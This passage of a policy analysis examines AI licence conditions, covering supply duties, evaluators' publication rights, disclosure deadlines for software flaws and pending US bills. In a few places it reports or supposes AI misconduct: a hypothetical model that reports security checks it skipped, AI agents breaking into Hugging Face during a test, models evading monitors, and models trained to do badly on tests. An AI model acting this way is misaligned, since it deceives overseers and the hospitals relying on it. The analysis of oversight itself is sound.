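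Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a more formal arrangement based on nuclear trade. An international agency would promote access to AI and a share in its benefits, and check that countries followed safety rules. Only countries that complied could buy advanced chips. This would give governments something in return for accepting inspections, but a country with chips and no frontier developer would still need someone else's permission to use a frontier model.

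A duty to supply can also conflict with a duty to restrict. If British law had required Anthropic to keep serving British hospitals in June, the company would have had to break either that law or the American order. Indian patent law offers a partial solution. When an owner has not had enough time to work an invention, the Controller can postpone the case for up to 12 months, and if a government order had prevented the work, that period starts only when the order ends. A supply condition for AI could similarly pause its deadlines while an order forbids supply, which would be fair to the developer but would still leave the hospital without a model.

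Nuclear trade also has a protection for customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for reasons outside their control. The closest equivalent for AI would be a copy of the model's weights, kept in an allied country, that a trustee could release if the service stopped. But sending the copy abroad would be an export, so the US government would have to agree in advance to give up some of its power to cut that country off. It might do so for Britain or Canada, but probably not for all 15 countries.

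### Continuity and limited capacity

Businesses also want assurance that a model will keep working, but their contracts usually give them little. Solicitors Journal notes that many providers can suspend a service when the law requires it, or end the contract at any time. Standard terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the provider's control, which excuses the provider from supplying the model but usually still requires the customer to pay.

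A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for notice, a lower fee if the provider substitutes a weaker model, and a right to leave without penalty. These terms split the cost of an interruption between the two parties but can't prevent one, so *Solicitors Journal* also advises clients to avoid building a critical process around a single model. This is good advice, but many small hospitals will have no one on staff who could move their systems to another model.

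Even when no order forbids supply, a provider may not have enough chips. Suppose a developer can answer 100 million requests an hour and its existing customers use 95 million. A new condition entitles 2,000 hospitals to 5,000 requests an hour each, or 10 million in total. If they all use their full share after an attack on hospital software, the developer is 5 million requests an hour short. A compulsory licence like Natco's would help only if another company had spare chips, and even then, as with the Fabry drug, that company might not be able to start in time.

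This objection is a good reason to reject an unlimited duty to supply, but a limited one could still work. The developer could reserve part of its capacity for critical services and sell it to others on the understanding that they may lose it in an emergency. In the example, reserving 10 million requests would slow existing customers by about 5% at the worst moment. That would be a small burden if it kept hospitals safe, but the reserved share would grow if schools, banks and police forces obtained similar rights.

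Shortages also make equal treatment more important, because a developer that must turn some customers away can favour its friends. A duty to offer non-discriminatory terms would require it to treat similar customers alike, as railways and telephone companies have long had to do. The developer could still charge less for large orders or refuse customers who failed a published security test. The duty would help prevent a political party from getting early access while its opponents do not, provided that it also bound the officials who approve the list of customers.

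### What would count as working a model

Condition W in the invented licence gives a developer 90 days to make its model available to any vetted hospital or utility at a listed price. It does not say what the hospital must actually receive. Regulators could measure compliance in several ways, each with a weakness:

| Test of compliance | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The developer lists a price | Rural hospitals cannot afford it |
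| Hospitals have accounts | Each account allows too few requests to be useful |
| Hospitals have the full model | Filters block the security work that they need it for |
| A set share of all hospitals use it | Many hospitals may not want it, which is not the developer's fault |

The Indian authorities considered what share of patients Bayer had supplied, as well as whether the drug was on sale. A similar test for W would be stricter than requiring a listed price, but it should count only hospitals that apply. The regulator would also need to examine why other hospitals had not applied, since a developer could otherwise improve its figures by using the form to discourage applications.

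A better version of W would oblige the developer to serve every qualified applicant within 90 days, at a price no higher than comparable customers pay. It would guarantee a minimum number of requests and the functions that a hospital needs to find and repair flaws in its own systems. It might also give more time to a developer that had made what Albanian patent law, in WIPO's *Provisions of Law on Compulsory Licensing*, calls "effective and serious preparations", such as ordering chips that arrived late.

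A good open-weight model would make W less necessary, because a hospital could run it without anyone's continuing consent. But Bayer's failed argument about Cipla is a reason to count an alternative only if hospitals can lawfully rely on it, and not if, say, the developer is suing to have it withdrawn.

W also conflicts with condition U, which limits advanced cyber functions to vetted defenders. If a developer admitted a rural hospital with weak login security, it could lose its licence under U if an intruder used the hospital's account, but refusing the hospital could lose it the licence under W. The regulator could avoid this by accepting a reasonable vetting procedure as compliance with both conditions. It should also help small hospitals pass the vetting, or W will mostly benefit large ones.

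A foreign government that adopted a condition like W would face the question that divided the Indian authorities, because serving a model from a data centre in Virginia is much like importing a drug. The government might insist on local servers, which could help with privacy or speed. But local servers would not have kept Fable running in June, because the American order applied to foreign nationals wherever the servers were. Only a local company with its own copy of the weights could have kept running it, and that company would probably have had to defy the United States.

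The penalty in W is also badly chosen. A developer that fails to serve some hospitals loses permission to release its model, so the hospitals it does serve lose the model too. The Paris Convention's order of remedies would be more suitable. The regulator could begin with a deadline and a fine, then require the developer to license the model to another hosting company for the neglected customers, and withdraw permission only if that failed. The host would need spare chips and strong security, since each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. A compulsory licence might also count as taking the developer's property, which is a separate constitutional question.

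## Conditions on publication

A hospital that gets a model under condition W might use it to find a flaw in software that many other hospitals run. The publication conditions in its licence determine whether it may warn them. These conditions can require the licensee to publish, to submit a text for review before publishing, or to withhold information temporarily or permanently.

A single licence can require publication, require the developer to be shown a draft first, and restrict what the paper contains. Suppose a developer gives a university laboratory access to an unreleased model. The laboratory must publish its results within six months, send the developer a draft 30 days before publication, and leave out any prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. The laboratory would break the licence by printing those prompts in an appendix, even if it sent the draft and published the paper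 on time.

A duty to submit drafts to the developer costs the laboratory a little time if the developer may only comment on them. If the developer may refuse approval, the laboratory in practice has to withhold anything the developer dislikes.

### Patents and secrecy orders

Patent law requires an inventor who wants exclusive rights to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The US patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months.

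Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency believes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order can apply to someone who has never worked for the government or taken its money. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison.

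Each secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for losses, and if the order ends, the patent office adds the lost time to the patent's term. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received an order covering an encryption device. He and his university protested, and the government lifted the order within months. Such protests are difficult because the inventor can't show the invention to outsiders, who then struggle to judge whether secrecy is justified.

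### Nuclear access permits

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but much of what they needed to know was secret. The Act's category of Restricted Data covers information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate energy. From the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission gave companies permits to see some of this data if they could explain how they would use it in their business.

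A permit came with terms on security, patents and disclosure. Employees needed clearances, and the company had to store documents under the Commission's rules. It could share the data only with people the Commission had authorised to receive it. It also gave up the right to claim compensation if the government put a secrecy order on an invention that resulted from its access, a right that inventors without permits kept.

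The secrecy rules for Restricted Data applied even to information that private researchers worked out for themselves. A similar rule for AI would restrict what a laboratory learned from its own experiments as well as what the developer told it. That would be a heavy burden on a university whose researchers expect to publish.

### Satellite images

The Commerce Department licenses private American imaging satellites under a 1992 law. Its licences have limited what companies may collect and what they may sell. Until 2014, for example, DigitalGlobe could not sell most customers images showing details smaller than about 50 centimetres, although its satellites could take sharper ones. Some earlier licences made companies wait 24 hours before releasing their sharpest images, presumably because fresh images are more useful for following troops. The department could also order companies to limit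 their operations during a crisis.

The same law required companies to offer a country's government the unprocessed images of its own territory on reasonable terms. A company could therefore be required to withhold some images and supply others.

These limits became less useful as foreign companies began to sell similar images. In 2020 the department rewrote its rules to take account of this:

| What the satellite offers | Conditions |
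|---|---|
| Images much like those from suppliers that the department does not license | Little more than the law itself requires |
| Images much like those from other US licensees, but from nobody else | Also a duty to obey orders that limit operations |
| Images that nobody else offers | Also temporary restrictions, normally for no more than three years in total |

This is close to the incremental-risk approach behind Anthropic's defence of Fable in June. Under a similar rule for AI, Commerce would have had to compare Fable with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 before restricting it. That would be harder than comparing satellite images, which can be ranked by the size of the smallest visible object, because two models may each be better at different parts of a cyberattack. The time limit would be easier to apply to AI. It makes officials justify a restriction again to keep it in place.

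### Snepp and review before publication

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American evacuation of Saigon, without submitting it for review. For the purposes of its lawsuit, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Snepp, a former CIA officer, had to give the government his profits from a book he had published without the agency's review. A law requiring every author to submit manuscripts would be a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow, but Snepp had agreed to review when he took a job with access to secrets. The majority thought the CIA needed a chance to check the book because a former officer might not recognise which details were harmful.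 Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the agreement existed to protect secrets and that the book had revealed none.

Snepp had already left the CIA, so the agency could no longer withdraw his access, but taking his profits still enforced his duty. A private developer would probably struggle to get the same remedy, because the Court relied on Snepp's position of trust and on national security. Even with that remedy, a developer would recover nothing from an evaluator that published its report for free.

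In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court enforced a similar review agreement but held that the CIA had to answer submissions within 30 days and could not block unclassified information. Those limits are a good model for AI contracts, since a developer with no deadline can suppress a draft by delaying its answer.

### Benchmark results

Software companies have long used licences to control what customers publish about their products. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published benchmark tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies adopted similar terms, now called DeWitt clauses.

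These clauses are not always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using one, because its wording could mislead customers into thinking that the law forbade them to publish. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from reviewing a product. It would probably help a blogger who tested a model under a developer's ordinary terms, but not a research group that had negotiated its contract.

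A ban on benchmarks would matter most before a model's release, when only a few organisations can test it. The terms for early access are often private, so outsiders can't tell how common these bans are. A better term would let testers publish but require them to include enough detail for others to repeat the test, as Google Cloud's standard terms have done for its services. This protects the developer from misleading results without stopping testers from publishing accurate ones.

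### Who controls an evaluator's report

Evaluators with deeper access usually accept stricter terms. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR attributed this to the sensitive information it had received. That explains the lawyers' role better than the communications staff's, since a communications team mainly protects a company's reputation.

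METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. They could decide which of their private information appeared in the report, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice.

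The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out, as long as it hadn't yet approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell whether a less candid evaluator made the same compromises.

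Evaluators can publish criticism under such arrangements. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but said Anthropic's evidence did not adequately establish this.

The terms became more contentious when developers began promising evaluators access similar to their own employees'. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of October 5.

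Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve full reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic's distinction between new and established evaluators is understandable, because a new evaluator may not know which details are dangerous. But it also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable until they have earned their independence. A time limit on approval, or a right to appeal, would reduce that pressure.

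OpenAI's position depends on who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it can remove a damaging finding even if it has no right to approve the report. For example, the number of times a model evaded its monitors could be both commercially sensitive and the main evidence that the model is unsafe.

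On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic said that it could not publish everything itself because some information would help attackers or competitors. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that these agreements give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

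Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, but they can protect it without editing an evaluator's conclusions. METR (2026) lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's output, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". These precautions, like the nuclear permits, control who sees the sensitive material, and they do not require the developer to approve METR's conclusions about it.

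### Warnings from trusted partners

The first members of Project Glasswing had agreements that kept their findings confidential. In a letter to Amodei, Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that a large utility or hospital could not warn smaller ones about flaws in software they shared. The letter appears in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

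Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. It told partners they could generally share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, software maintainers or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported the company as saying there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. Partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them.

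Gottheimer and Anthropic both described the agreements without quoting them, so outsiders can't tell whose account is more accurate. Even if Anthropic's account is right, a clause that protects a partner's secrets should not stop that partner from revealing them. A better clause would prohibit Anthropic and other members from disclosing a hospital's findings but let the hospital disclose them. The revised terms, which let each partner decide whether to share, come close to this.

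The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners' findings had previously gone to Anthropic and not to other defenders. Anthropic promised in June to show US officials threat reports before publishing them. It did not promise to wait for approval, so officials get advance notice but no stated right to edit. Anthropic also agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 partners had to report what they found, because there is no public list of them to ask.

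Developers also restrict what people can publish about flaws they report in the developers' systems. Anthropic posted bug-bounty terms on HackerOne, a site through which companies pay for such reports. One version prohibited researchers from revealing even the existence of a flaw until they had written confirmation from Anthropic. It also supported researchers' right to publish eventually and referred them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, in a sentence that set no deadline of its own.

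### How long to withhold a software flaw

Anthropic does set deadlines for other companies' software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic itself finds, and its new limits apply to reports from January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* compares them with those of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software:

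| Policy | Critical and high-severity flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before January 1, 2027 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Anthropic, from that date | 30 days | 45 days |
| Project Zero, at present | 90 days | 90 days |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | 30 days |

The case for delaying publication is that a public description of a flaw helps attackers until users have installed a fix. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Many reports were probably too recent for a fix, but publishing full details of the unfixed flaws that day would have exposed a great many users. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a fix appears before publishing full technical details.

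Shorter deadlines also put pressure on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by suggesting fixes and agreeing a pace with projects before sending them many reports.

The case for a fixed limit is that secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Anthropic says that different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so a criminal may discover it during the delay. Users who don't know about the flaw can't switch the program off or watch for an attack. A software maker with no deadline can also postpone an expensive repair while its customers remain at risk.

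A deadline does little if the party that set it can keep extending it. A few weeks after Anthropic opened its public dashboard of findings, the security company VulnCheck noted that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without appearing there. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already past the deadline. The extension may have been kind to overworked maintainers, but it made the deadline less credible.

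Anthropic's dashboard lists a hash, a string of characters computed from the details, for each finding. Nobody can practically work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This is a useful compromise between publishing and withholding, because Anthropic can prove what it had recorded without helping an attacker in the meantime.

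Condition P in the invented licence requires the developer to hold back newly found flaws for 45 days. This is a minimum delay, whereas Anthropic's and Project Zero's limits are meant to be maximums. Under P, a developer could not publish a flaw on day 10 even if the software maker had already fixed it, and would not have to publish it after day 45. P would also stop the developer from warning users about an attack already under way, for which Anthropic's policy sets a target of seven days. P should instead set a maximum, end the delay early when a fix is available or an attack begins, and let the developer tell the software maker immediately.

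### A fault the developer wants kept quiet

Suppose an evaluator works inside a company that holds the invented licence. Two weeks before a model's release, the evaluator discovers from internal logs that the model sometimes reports completing security checks that it skipped. Hospitals plan to use the model for those checks. The developer says the logs are confidential, promises to fix the fault after release, and asks the evaluator to leave it out of the report.

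P requires the developer to publish a summary of "its safety tests". The developer could argue that the evaluator's tests are not its own, or mention them in a sentence too vague for any hospital to understand the problem. It could even argue that the fault is a newly found software flaw, so P forbids it to publish anything until a month after the release.

The evaluator is not a party to the licence, so P gives it no right to publish. If its contract resembles the one Reuters saw, publishing findings from the logs would breach it. The developer might sue, but it could do more harm by refusing access to the next model, because an evaluator that loses access to a leading developer may have little left to evaluate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided.

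The developer has a fair claim to keep some details private, because the logs might reveal how its monitoring works and so help someone evade it. Hospitals need to know that the model may report checks it has not done, and roughly how often, but they don't need the logs. If the fault were a way around the model's safeguards, the developer would have a good reason to withhold the method until it had a fix, but not to deny that the problem existed.

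A better version of P would separate the finding from the details:

- The published summary would cover outside evaluations, and the evaluator would write its own part.
- The evaluator could tell the regulator about a serious fault at once, whatever its contract provided.
- The developer could ask to withhold particular details for up to 30 days, and the regulator could extend this once, with written reasons.
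- The report would mark every redaction, and no redaction could hide the existence or seriousness of a fault after the model's release.

The evaluator could also publish a hash of its finding on the day it told the developer, so that nobody could later dispute when the developer knew.

These terms would raise free speech questions about compelled disclosure if a government imposed them, although Mark thinks the First Amendment does not rule out regulation (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025). Giving confidential details to a regulator could also raise the property question in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned trade secrets in pesticide data.

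A practical objection is that developers will show evaluators less if they can't control what the evaluators publish. METR's experience supports this, since it offered companies a silent exit partly to maintain good relations with them. A voluntary scheme may have to give developers some control in exchange for access, but a government licence could make that access a condition too, and a developer that refused would not be allowed to release its model.

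## Bills that would attach conditions by statute

In the United States, a government licence of that kind would need an act of Congress. By early December 2026, members had made several competing proposals, but none had become law. Some would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, while others would require no approval but let the government stop a release.

In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework under which companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes to manage risk, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents.

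OpenAI also favoured licensing that year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how lawmakers later moved towards a milder approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety plans. Blumenthal and Hawley also asked for less in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require Energy Department tests of the largest models before release. The department would then send Congress a plan recommending, among other things, "licensing requirements", according to the text on congress.wiki. A later Congress would have to decide whether to adopt them.

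### Approval before release or a power to stop

Suppose a developer finishes a model, and tests suggest it might help criminals break into hospital networks, but nobody knows how reliably. If the law requires approval, the developer can't release the model until it satisfies the regulator. If the government only has the power to stop a model, the developer can release it immediately, and it stays available unless officials find enough evidence to justify an order.

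An understaffed office will delay harmless models if it has to approve each one, and will miss some dangerous models if its only power is to stop them.

The choice between requiring approval before release and relying on a power to stop a model afterwards matters most for published weights. An order issued after release could shut down a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would do little about weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. Congress could therefore reasonably require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, and rely on the power to stop a model when access is through an API.

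The main proposals, and the European power closest to them, compare as follows:

| Proposal | When the government can block or stop a model | Who decides | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The developer has no approval to release it | Commerce Department | Licence | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | It seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | Safety standards with a power to stop | Discussion draft |
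| FRONTIER Act (July version) | It poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Power to stop | In committee; Trahan has revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | After a serious incident | Homeland Security Department | Power to stop | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | It poses a near-term risk above stated levels of harm | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Power to stop | Private draft |
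| Sanders and Casar's bill | The developer has no approval to deploy it | Federal government, under a new AI department's rules | Licence, plus a ban on superintelligence | Unveiled in September |
| Jayapal's charters | The company has no charter, or a high-risk system has no approval | Congress, or a new authority for smaller companies | Licence | Outline |
| EU AI Act | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Power to stop | In force |

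Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the MONITOR Act a "full-on licensing regime". They think it would in effect formalise the approvals the Trump administration already gives informally. Developers would mainly gain a formal decision that they could contest.

Senator Adam Schiff, the bill's sponsor, argues that voluntary promises cannot survive competition. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his view that companies putting safety first risk falling behind their rivals. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but it doesn't show that the rule has to be a licence, because a power to stop would also apply to everyone.

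Some proposals would make a developer wait for a government test before releasing a model, without clearly requiring the government's permission. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's staffing.

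Congressman Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give a similar task to the National Security Agency, which would check whether a model could be used for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. This would give officials up to 60 days to prepare, but the review would amount to a licence only if the agency could also refuse permission.

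### What would bring a model under the law

A model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The breach began in an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Approval at the point of release, as in the MONITOR Act, would have come too late to prevent the breach.

The other two main bills would apply at earlier stages. SAFE would have evaluators test a model before its developer deploys it, even internally. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the July version of FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

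Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. It may therefore not cover the breach that OpenAI disclosed.

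Its financial test is also strange. To be covered, a system must have used more than $100 million of computing in training, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this leaves out any new model in its first year on sale, however dangerous it is. The Homeland Security Department might treat each new Claude or GPT model as a continuation of the last one, but Congress would do better to say so in the bill.

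Anthropic's draft instead bases coverage on the whole company. Under the June framework on which Anthropic based the draft, the rules apply to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending threshold would cover a rich laboratory that had not yet sold anything.

The proposals also differ in how much danger the government must show. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft would allow the government to block a model only if:

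- it could foreseeably cause, in the near term, over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people; and
- the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

The law firm Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. The test concerns harm that could happen, so this doesn't show that the threshold is too high. A bigger problem is that it's unclear how likely the harm must be. If officials think there is a 5% chance that a model will help someone disable a hundred hospitals, a judge could reasonably call that a foreseeable risk or dismiss it as speculation.

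FRONTIER's phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" describes an attack that is about to happen better than it describes a model that could slowly give more people dangerous skills. But the bill's information requirements apply even when there is no emergency. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a "critical safety incident" to include stolen weights, loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

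Definitions like this can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report.

### Who tests the model

SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER would instead rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers. The licence in FRONTIER is for these organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee them, and would have 180 days to write the rules.

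Government evaluators can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, and they don't depend on a developer for their next contract. But the government would have to recruit people whom developers also want to hire. Private organisations could grow faster, though if developers choose and pay them, they'd have the same reason to please them as the evaluators whose contracts let companies influence their reports.

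FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, so its assessors would mainly judge whether a developer's own plan is adequate. Under SAFE, the government would set standards that models must meet. These would give evaluators firmer criteria to test against, provided the government can update them as quickly as models change.

Both approaches let the Commerce Secretary decide whether to stop a model. That is defensible in an emergency, but the secretary also promotes American exports and answers to the president, and so may have other reasons to favour or punish a company. Published criteria and quick court review would reduce this concern.

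### Conditions the bills would allow

Most of the proposed duties concern information. SAFE would require safety frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic's draft would require public reports on new models and would have outside evaluators tell Commerce about an imminent danger within 72 hours. These are general rules, like California's, rather than licence conditions. Under MONITOR, however, the government could make similar duties conditions of approval, if the final text allows it.

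SAFE also has the most unusual condition. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" used to develop them, which presumably include computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. They interpret this as enough authority for CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors without people.

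A limit on inputs is the easier to check. Suppose CAISI allowed a developer to double its training computation each year. An inspector could count the chips and measure how long they ran. But if better methods also made each unit of computation three times as productive, the developer would have the equivalent of six times as much computation, and the limit would slow it much less than CAISI intended.

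Limiting capabilities directly would account for better methods. But developers do not know exactly how capable a model will be until they test it, and by then they may have finished training it. CAISI would therefore have to require tests during training and a pause if results rise too fast. This would work only if developers could not easily game the tests, for instance by training a model to do badly on them.

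On November 30, Amodei proposed a simpler limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. A model finished on March 1 could immediately summarise contracts for customers, but could not help train its successor until the end of April or the end of May. This use condition would apply to the developer itself. Only the developer's own records would show a breach, so enforcing it would probably require on-site evaluators, which Amodei also proposed.

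A power to stop a model could also let the government impose narrower conditions on it. FRONTIER would allow the Commerce Secretary to "restrict" a model instead of suspending it. An order could, for example, leave a model on the market but limit its advanced cyber functions to vetted defenders, much like condition U in the invented licence. That would be less disruptive than a full shutdown and easier to justify.

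Condition W, which guarantees hospitals access at a listed price, would be harder to add, because a statute that lets officials stop dangerous models does not obviously authorise them to set the price hospitals pay. If Congress wants a supply condition, it should write one into the statute.

### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

Jayapal's ten-year charter has the longest period of any of the proposals. A developer might release dozens of models in that time, so a charter gives little assurance that each one is safe. It is better suited to lasting features of a company, such as who sits on its board. Her framework therefore also requires approval for individual high-risk systems.

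An emergency order needs a much shorter time limit because officials issue it quickly and on incomplete evidence. The satellite rules normally cap temporary restrictions at three years in total, which would be far too long for a model that competitors might overtake within months. An order could expire after a few weeks unless officials renewed it with new evidence. That would also give the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly.

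Unless Congress included an exemption, courts would have a larger role than they had in June, because the export statute's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act would not cover a new AI statute. A developer could use evidence about rival models to argue that an order was arbitrary.

Jayapal's charters are an exception because Congress would vote on them. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to Congress, which need not give reasons for its votes. A large company that lost such a vote would have fewer ways to contest it than a small company that the new federal authority turned down.

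Anthropic's draft goes furthest to protect developers. Only Commerce could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. If those rules had applied to the export order in June, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge before Fable went offline. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with competing models would probably have made that difficult.

Anthropic benefits from such a rule, but that isn't a reason to reject it. A better objection is that a judge may have to evaluate classified evidence about an unfamiliar system within hours. Judges sometimes grant emergency orders that fast, but they usually have a clearer idea of the harm. A reasonable compromise would let Commerce stop a model for a few days on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

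Amodei's later outline seems less restrictive than his company's draft. The outline would give the government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, whereas the draft focuses on serious harm in the near term.

The AI Kill Switch Act would impose fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Over a year, the higher fine would total about $7.3 billion, a significant sum even for a leading developer. Sanders and Casar's bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Prison would deter executives more than fines, but prosecutors would need a clear definition of the offence. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and experts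 could dispute how that definition applies to almost any model.

### Federal minimums and state laws

A developer with federal approval might still have to meet stricter state rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision, which she summarised on November 19, would override only state laws that protect people less than the bill does.

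The change addresses a criticism of the Great American AI Act, the proposal from which FRONTIER grew. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. Trahan may also have lost support because of the change. Republican Jay Obernolte, who led the July version with her, had not formally joined the revised bill by December 4, although the two were still talking.

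SAFE, whose sponsors include Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, would also set a federal minimum. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, as would a draft under negotiation in the Senate in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies.

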